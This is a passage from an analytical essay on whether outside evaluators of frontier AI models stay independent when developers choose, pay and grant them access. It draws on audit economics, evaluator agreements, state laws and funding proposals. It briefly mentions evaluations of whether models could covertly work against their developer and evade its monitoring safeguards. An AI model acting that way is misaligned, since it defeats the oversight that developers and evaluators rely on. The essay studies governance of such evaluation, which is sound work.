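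This is unusually direct evidence of how access can affect reporting, because the evaluators described the pressure themselves. Audit researchers have to infer such pressure from accruals and audit opinions. The evaluators were concerned about outside evaluation in general rather than METR's income, but that concern could still make a report milder. They stood by their findings and disclosed the pressure, so readers can allow for it.

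In September, after the attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI developers, with access to their internal systems. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies still wanted strict editorial control on October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

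Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

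Neither reply is a complete denial. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's answer does not rule out control over parts of a report. The companies may also have been describing positions they reached after October 5.

Developers have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because an evaluator could pass a training method to a rival. But judging a model's risk may require the same information. If an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring system misses a quarter of dangerous actions, and the developer redacts the description of the system as a trade secret, outsiders can read the finding but can't check it.

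One precaution under discussion would prevent evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but if it applied to a whole organisation, it would leave that organisation with a single client. It has not prevented METR as an organisation from reaching agreements with both Anthropic, in October, and OpenAI, in November.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR and its three tiers

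On October 15 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

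This gives METR a stronger position than it had under the June terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that hides an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret now risks a public complaint from METR. METR will still depend on Anthropic's employees to explain what METR's staff see, and Anthropic is encouraging those employees to share information as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

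Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic chose METR and decided how much access to give it, whereas a bank doesn't choose its regulator.

METR belongs to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
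- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge.
- Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights to the second tier, along with access like an employee's.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic has a reasonable case for starting cautiously with an organisation that hasn't handled such secrets before. But the prospect of promotion gives a first-tier evaluator something to lose by writing a harsh review, much as an auditor with no consulting work might be lenient in the hope of winning some. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing in advance what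 an evaluator must do to move up.

### Faculty and Accenture

The commercial evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave), and assessments of whether models act as intended. Anthropic said that month that what Faculty could see and how it would report were not yet settled. It described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

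Reuters' reports do not state Faculty's fee for the work or confirm who pays it. Even a disclosed fee might be a poor measure of what Faculty's owner, Accenture, has at stake, because Accenture is also a commercial partner of Anthropic. Suppose an evaluation contract were worth $2 million a year and the rest of Accenture's business with Anthropic were worth $50 million. A critical report could put all $52 million at risk, and a reader who knew only about the evaluation fee would know about less than 4% of that income.

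Even $52 million would be a small share of Accenture's revenue. But as in an audit firm, it may be a much larger share of the business handled by the managers responsible for the relationship. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, and that independence and transparency are therefore critical.

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September, calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. An evaluator that does other business with the same developer is more exposed to retaliation, because the developer could also cancel contracts unrelated to safety testing.

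### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16 the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and leading AI companies. The accord calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

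ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to share some of its researchers' resources, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI at thezvi, compared the terms:

| Assessor | Task | Duration | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, after redactions |
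| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Not stated | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Not stated | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

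The quoted terms do not mention payment for any of the four. METR's policy rules out a fee, and Apollo's suggests that it asked for one. There is no similar basis for guessing about Transluce or Goodfire.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo's staff that OpenAI ignored a warning from a monitoring system, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

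That protects OpenAI from rumours, but assessors first have to hear about the problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), published by Boise State Public Radio, agrees with its account of the restrictions on staff contact. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee therefore can't speak to Apollo privately, although METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews.

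Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. They may have a grievance, but one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and knew what they had needed.

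Mowshowitz welcomed the four projects as useful research but noted that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An auditor examines a company's accounts as a whole, and a client that could limit the audit to one subsidiary would have much less to fear from it. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run OpenAI selected, and OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

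Goodfire's position is unusual because, according to The Information, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI could make another offer, and Goodfire's owners would gain far more from a sale of that size than from an assessment fee.

### Who can end each arrangement

The developer chose the evaluator and controls access in all seven of the private arrangements below. The last row covers the two government agencies:

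| Arrangement | Selects the evaluator | Pays for the work | Grants access | Can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and offices | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not stated | Anthropic | Not stated |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not stated | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI | Ends after four months; early exit not stated |
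| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI | Ends after six weeks; early exit not stated |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI | Not stated |
| CAISI and AISI at OpenAI | Voluntary agreement | Government | OpenAI | Voluntary agreement |

The entries for METR's pay follow from its policy of taking no compensation for risk assessments. A developer that issues an evaluator's laptops and accounts can in practice take them back, regardless of the contract terms. An evaluator can also resign publicly, which might embarrass the developer, but the evaluator would lose the access it needs to show that something was wrong.

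A developer that hires evaluators on short contracts seldom needs to dismiss one, since it can decline to renew the contract. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week project with another of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI could see the results of the first project before committing to the second.

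## What the audit evidence implies for evaluators with few clients

In DeAngelo's theory, an auditor can resist pressure from one client because it could lose many others by giving in. Evaluators of frontier AI models have few clients, so they have less reason to resist. The audit studies help show how serious this problem is, but only where evaluators face the same pressures as auditors.

### The bond with four clients

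In the simplest version of the bond, the chance of exposure has to be above 1/(n − 1) for an evaluator with n equal clients. With four clients, that is about 33%. With two, exposure would have to be certain. The earlier rough guess of 5% for an auditor's chance of exposure is far below both.

An evaluator that kept to the international accounting limit of 15% of income per client would need at least seven clients, because six could supply only 90% of its income. Even with seven equal clients, if exposure for leniency toward one would lose it the other six, the chance of exposure would have to be above about 17% for the expected loss to exceed the fee it kept by being lenient.

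An evaluator funded only by fees from frontier developers may not find seven clients. If ten developers each hired one evaluator, and seven chose the same one, its rivals would share the other three and exceed the cap. A strict cap would then leave only one evaluator in business, unless developers hired several at once.

Income from other customers would make an evaluator less dependent on each developer. If four developers each pay $2 million a year, the evaluator needs a total income of about $13.3 million to keep each one's share at 15%, so about $5.3 million must come from other customers. Some of that could come from companies that use AI, which Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want evaluators to serve along with those that build it. They would bar evaluators from selling advice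 or repair work to the companies they evaluate, for the same reason that Congress restricted auditors' consulting.

The next table starts from four equal clients and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|
| Simplest case | 33% |
| Other income worth as much as all four clients, which exposure would also end | 14% |
| Penalties worth twice one client's quasi-rents | 20% |
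| Penalties worth 20 times one client's quasi-rents | 4% |
| Giving way raises the chance of keeping the client by only 30 percentage points | 10% |
| Exposure costs one-fifth of the evaluator's other business | Even certain exposure is not enough |

Heavy penalties make the most difference, as they do for auditors. A lower risk of dismissal also helps a great deal, and a multi-year contract could provide it. Other income protects independence only if the customers who provide it would leave after a scandal.

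The four developers may also act like a single client. They face similar questions, such as how much misbehaviour in a test counts as a warning sign. If all four want the same lenient answer, the evaluator doesn't risk losing any of them by giving it.

### What an unpaid evaluator can lose

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer earns no quasi-rent in DeAngelo's sense. But if it lost access, it would be unable to test that developer's models and could also lose its influence on the developer's safety decisions, and that influence may be the main reason it does the work.

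An evaluator that loses a developer as a client also loses the use of what it has learned about that developer's systems. Suppose three employees spend six months learning how one company stores its records and monitors its AI agents. Little of that knowledge would help them at another company. As with low-balling, the six months are a sunk cost, and the pressure to keep the client comes from the future work the knowledge would make possible.

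In auditing, such start-up costs protect the incumbent because a company that dismisses its auditor must hire another. A developer that isn't required to have an outside evaluator can dismiss one without hiring a replacement. Doing so may even save the developer money, since working with an evaluator takes up employees' time.

Caring about safety can make an evaluator value access more. It might tone down one finding because it expects to discover something worse next year if it keeps its access. That could be sensible in a single case, but the same argument will apply next year, and an evaluator that always accepts it will never publish anything that would make it lose access.

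Developers also have security reasons to refuse access. Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety work, has said that outside evaluators "already face significant access constraints". According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, developers will not let outsiders examine a model's internal computations because doing so could reveal trade secrets. The paper proposes secure hardware that would let evaluators analyse a model without being able to copy it.

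Google has tried a related method with AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which Google could not see AVERI's questions and AVERI could not see the weights of Google's Gemini model, the numbers that determine its behaviour. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but no safety score for Gemini was made public. The method removes one reason to refuse access, but it does not give evaluators a right to access models or publish results.

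Contracts can help protect an evaluator's access during a review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing on access to systems, information and staff before the review begins, so that a developer is less able to restrict it when the findings become uncomfortable. An evaluator that hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to please the developer. If the agreed terms are too narrow, they could also stop the evaluator from following up on something unexpected.

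### What donations remove and what they leave

An evaluator funded by donations has no fees to lose. Donations can also add to the bond, because donors who want independent evaluations might stop giving if they learned that the evaluator had hidden a problem. An evaluator with four cooperative developers and generous donors is therefore closer to the table's case with other income than to its simplest case.

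An evaluator can depend on a few donors much as an auditor can depend on a few clients. Epoch AI's list of supporters includes grants of $6.9 million in April 2023 and $4.1 million in April 2024, alongside gifts of $600,000 or less from individuals.

Donors and developers usually want different things. A donor that worries about AI may prefer an alarming report, so its influence could make an evaluator too harsh. A donor that owns shares in a developer might prefer a reassuring one. Either donor could influence the evaluator without asking for a particular result, if the evaluator can guess what it wants.

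AVERI's supporters show how varied these interests can be. They include foundations, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). An insurance business would probably gain if audits became common. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, said the employees who gave money "would love to see more accountability", which may be true, but METR now refuses such gifts.

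Evaluators may also have personal ties to developers. Barnes, METR's founder, used to work at OpenAI and has written that she sold all her shares in the company to limit real or perceived conflicts of interest. Selling shares removes a financial stake, but not friendships or shared assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' employees often share social circles and think alike about AI's risks. An evaluator could then miss a problem for the same reason the developer did, even without any pressure.

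### Whether evaluators face the same deterrents as auditors

Fear of legal and reputational losses is one of the better explanations for why auditors are strict with large clients. That fear depends on conditions that are mostly weaker for AI evaluators.

Investors who lose money can sue an auditor over a misleading opinion. Someone harmed by an AI model would have more trouble connecting the harm to an evaluator's report, especially a confidential one they never saw. Evaluators may have more to fear from developers than from people harmed by the models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who tested its models in good faith, and that company policies often discouraged such research.

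Some proposals would reduce evaluators' liability further. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. In DeAngelo's terms, the bill would keep the penalty for hiding a problem the evaluator has found but remove the penalty for a careless search. An evaluator anxious to keep a client could then search less thoroughly with little legal risk.

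An evaluator is harder to blame for an AI failure than an auditor is for an accounting failure, even when the AI failure is visible, as the attack on Hugging Face was. An evaluation covers a particular version of a system in particular conditions, and Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months. By the time something goes wrong, the evaluator can often say that the model or its safeguards have changed. An auditor is less able to use this excuse, because accounts describe a fixed year.

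AI evaluation also has no established counterpart to the US regulator that inspects audit files. Without one, outsiders will seldom learn that an evaluator found a problem and left it out of the report, and this could be true even if the model later causes serious harm.

Demand from customers may be the most promising of these deterrents. Brundage told Fortune that large companies might insist on audits before they buy AI models, and insurers and investors might do the same. All three groups would want an evaluator that finds faults. The threat of losing their trust could serve as the bond, but they would need enough detail to tell a strict evaluation from a lenient one.

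The favourable audit findings therefore transfer poorly to AI evaluators. Most come from large firms with many clients, in countries where investors can sue and regulators inspect. The closer matches are the smallest US audit firms before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, individual Chinese auditors before 2001, and Taiwanese partners outside the largest international firms. All of them showed signs of leniency towards important clients. But these were commercial auditors, whereas many AI evaluators are nonprofits whose staff chose the work because they worry about AI.

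### Why a developer might want a strict or a lenient evaluator

An evaluator's reputation may be worth more to it than any single client. The field is small, and its leading organisations have little to offer except credible findings. Employees who care about the mission might also resign or speak publicly if their managers hid a serious risk. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* claims that its experts' public reputations make them harder to pressure. The company is advertising its own method, but the reasoning is similar to DeAngelo's.

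Developers may also need a report that others believe, and they gain little trust from an evaluator known to be lenient. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges that outside assessments may help build confidence in safety claims. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* predicts that developers will volunteer for verification to earn "a trusted signal" and more legal certainty, though Fathom campaigns for this system and so has reason to be optimistic.

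Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show that concern for reputation does not always keep evaluators strict. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first refused the top rating. Investors relied on the ratings anyway. A lenient agency can keep its reputation for years if its mistakes appear only in a crisis. The same could be true of an evaluator that approves a model with a rare but dangerous fault.

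If the law attaches a benefit to a report, the report can also be valuable to a developer without being credible. Connecticut's 2026 law set up a trial of up to five verification organisations, and a company they approve can use the result as evidence in a civil case. For that purpose, a developer needs an approved verifier but has no particular reason to prefer a strict one. Gujarat's polluting plants were in much the same position when they bought the cheapest report that satisfied the regulator.

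Which of these motives is stronger probably depends on the finding. A well-known nonprofit has a lot to lose by concealing that a model helped its testers make a weapon. It has much less to lose by softening its wording or skipping a test that might annoy the developer, because outsiders can't see the stricter report it would otherwise have written.

### Analogy and direct evidence

The argument that fee dependence makes AI evaluators lenient rests mostly on an analogy with auditing. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use the example of Enron and Arthur Andersen and state that research on auditing shows a systematic bias towards findings that please management. The audit literature is far more mixed. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues say more cautiously that evaluators who need continuous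 demand from developers could have an incentive to produce favourable assessments.

These arguments show that a motive exists but can't show how often evaluators act on it. The most direct evidence so far comes from METR and Redwood researchers, who admitted that worry about discouraging future access affected how they wrote their Hugging Face report. This evidence covers only one report, relies on the researchers' own account of their motives, and includes no comparison with what they would have written otherwise.

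Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluator independence is hard to study for this reason. They built a simulation in which language models play AI companies, regulators and funders, and used it to study whether an evaluator should keep its test questions secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap between test scores and users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The simulated evaluator never had to choose between reporting honestly and keeping a client, so the result doesn't show whether depending on clients makes evaluators lenient.

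The topics Kalkar and colleagues list for further research include when and why evaluators can be swayed. They also suggest testing AI evaluators the way forensic laboratories sometimes test their staff, by mixing planted samples in with real cases. Researchers could plant a known flaw in a model, give the model to several evaluators, and tell half of them that the developer is considering another contract. Comparing each evaluator's working notes with its final report would show whether an evaluator that didn't report the flaw had missed it or left it out. With so few evaluators to recruit, though, the experiment could detect only a large effect.

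A simpler comparison would use models tested by two organisations, only one of which has a commercial relationship with the developer. Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings in this way. Both organisations would need similar access and similar tests, since otherwise one might write a milder report only because it had seen less.

### Rules on pay, personal interests and shopping

Each of the main remedies changes a different part of the bond condition:

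| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No pay that depends on results; recusal of staff with shares | Private gains from a favourable report | Hope of future contracts and access |
| Standard terms for all evaluators | The developer's ability to find a more lenient rival | The developer's choice of evaluator |
| Inspection and licences that regulators can revoke | The chance of exposure and the penalty | Disputes about what a good evaluation is |
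| Assigned evaluators paid from a common fund | The link between leniency and future fees | Access, and dependence on the fund |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Who pays when a harmful model passes | Harm beyond the insurance limit |

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions, called AEF-1, that cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal. Under the recusal rule, people who hold shares in a developer, or whose immediate family does, should not take part in evaluating it.

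These rules are easy to adopt and defend, but they hardly affect the main calculation. An evaluator with four clients on fixed fees still needs a 33% chance of exposure. Strict recusal also shrinks an already small pool of experts, because many come from AI companies and, as Koivula and Tlaie note, often cannot sell their shares for some time.

Outsiders also struggle to check whether an evaluator follows the rules. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to real evaluation projects and used observable signs to judge access and independence, because the contracts were not public.

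*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal from January 2026, goes further. It would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would impose waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. This would lower d in the bond condition, the benefit of giving way, because a rival would have to work under the same terms. But a rival could still judge more leniently. The waiting periods would also make it harder for evaluators to hire.

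The proposal also calls for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US audit regulator, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Partnership on AI similarly recommends public registers, published disciplinary decisions and professional indemnity insurance. Inspection and discipline make exposure more likely and its consequences more severe, which matters most to an evaluator with few clients. Indemnity insurance makes compensation more certain but moves part of the penalty from the evaluator to its insurer.

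Inspectors need a standard to inspect against, but Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Until they do, an inspector may be unable to tell a lenient judgement from an honest disagreement. Magee and Tseng's argument about auditing suggests that a client's threat to leave is also most believable where evaluators can honestly disagree.

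### What the Illinois and California laws require

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement. Under SB 315, which became law in July 2026, large frontier developers must have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies.

If "financially independent" is read strictly, an auditor could not take its fee from the developer it audits, so somebody else would have to pay. On a looser reading, the auditor could take the fee but could not own shares in the developer or have other business with it. This would leave the few-client problem as it is.

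The law stops a developer from threatening to go without an auditor, but the developer can still threaten to switch to another one, which is easier when more auditors are approved. A compulsory audit could therefore increase demand for both strict and lenient auditors.

California's SB 813 creates an official designation for evaluators who demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" to the state's Government Operations Agency, but developers don't have to use designated evaluators. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues list both as enacted in September 2026. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead reports that SB 813 failed, and describes a version that would have protected approved developers from some lawsuits. The November account by Kalkar and colleagues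 cites the enacted bill and mentions no such protection.

A designation that the state can revoke gives an evaluator something to lose. A register only shows the public who is in business, unless an agency also investigates complaints. Neither changes who chooses or pays the evaluator. The European Union was still working on its requirements in June 2026, when the European Commission asked experts in its *Call for participants* (2026) how independent and qualified outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be.

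### Pooled fees and assigned evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at mid-2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would move to a different developer after a set period.

The proposed fund would remove much of a developer's power over an evaluator's income. But under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund and companies would join voluntarily, so a developer unhappy with a report could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into a trust to cover the board's costs for six years, so it can't cut off that money after one unwelcome decision, but the board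 depends on Meta to add more later.

Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory. A fund administrator would assign evaluators based on their expertise and the quality of their past work, and pay them for completing agreed stages of work. Developers could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick another. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for favourable results or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto.

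This plan is close to the system that worked in Gujarat. It addresses the main problem most directly, because it brings d close to zero even for an evaluator with only one or two developers. The repeat tests would also raise the chance of exposure.

Paying evaluators from a fund doesn't give them access to a developer's systems, however. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore give an arbitration authority the final say in disputes over access, and would let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A developer could then no longer pass by withholding information. Both rules need legislation, and most of the institutions in the plan do not exist yet.

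Assigning evaluators randomly or in rotation would keep the administrator from favouring lenient ones, but it would also prevent the administrator from choosing the best-qualified one when only two or three organisations understand a particular risk.

Using government evaluators is another way to separate fees from findings. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a bigger role for public bodies where preventing a risk is especially important and both developers and private evaluators have competing incentives. They also suggest that these bodies could require developers to give outside evaluators access. But government testing is expensive, and agencies may struggle to attract skilled people.

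### Insurers with their own capital at risk

The Institute for Law and AI proposes replacing evaluators that developers choose and pay with insurers. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and insurers would judge the risk because they would pay if something went wrong. In another post, the institute notes that once an insurer has sold a policy, it benefits directly from any reduction in risk.

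DeAngelo's bond depends on someone showing that the auditor knew of a problem, but an insurer pays a valid claim whether it hid the danger, missed it or never looked. Suppose an insurer earns $2 million a year from a policy that covers losses up to $200 million. If it overlooks a weakness that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a full claim, its expected costs rise by $2 million a year, which wipes out its profit. The insurer therefore has a reason to be strict even if the developer is its only client.

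But the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. A $20 billion disaster would cost this insurer the same $200 million as a much smaller one, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Insurers can also exclude AI risks from their policies, and they lack records of past losses to set prices from. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a national database of AI incidents to fill that gap, and a federal scheme for large, connected losses that private insurers could not absorb.

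Trout (2024) points to government support for terrorism insurance and for nuclear power operators as precedents for such a scheme. But if the government covers the largest losses, insurers again have little reason to guard against them, and somebody else has to judge whether a model is safe enough. Trout also warns that companies facing liability may find it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on safety.

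Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a way to give developers a reason to want strict evaluations. If the law made them share the cost of one another's catastrophic failures, they might insure one another, as many large US law firms do. Each developer would then want its rivals' evaluators to be thorough. But developers would also share an interest in mild standards for everyone, and an evaluator that worked for their shared insurer would again have a single client.
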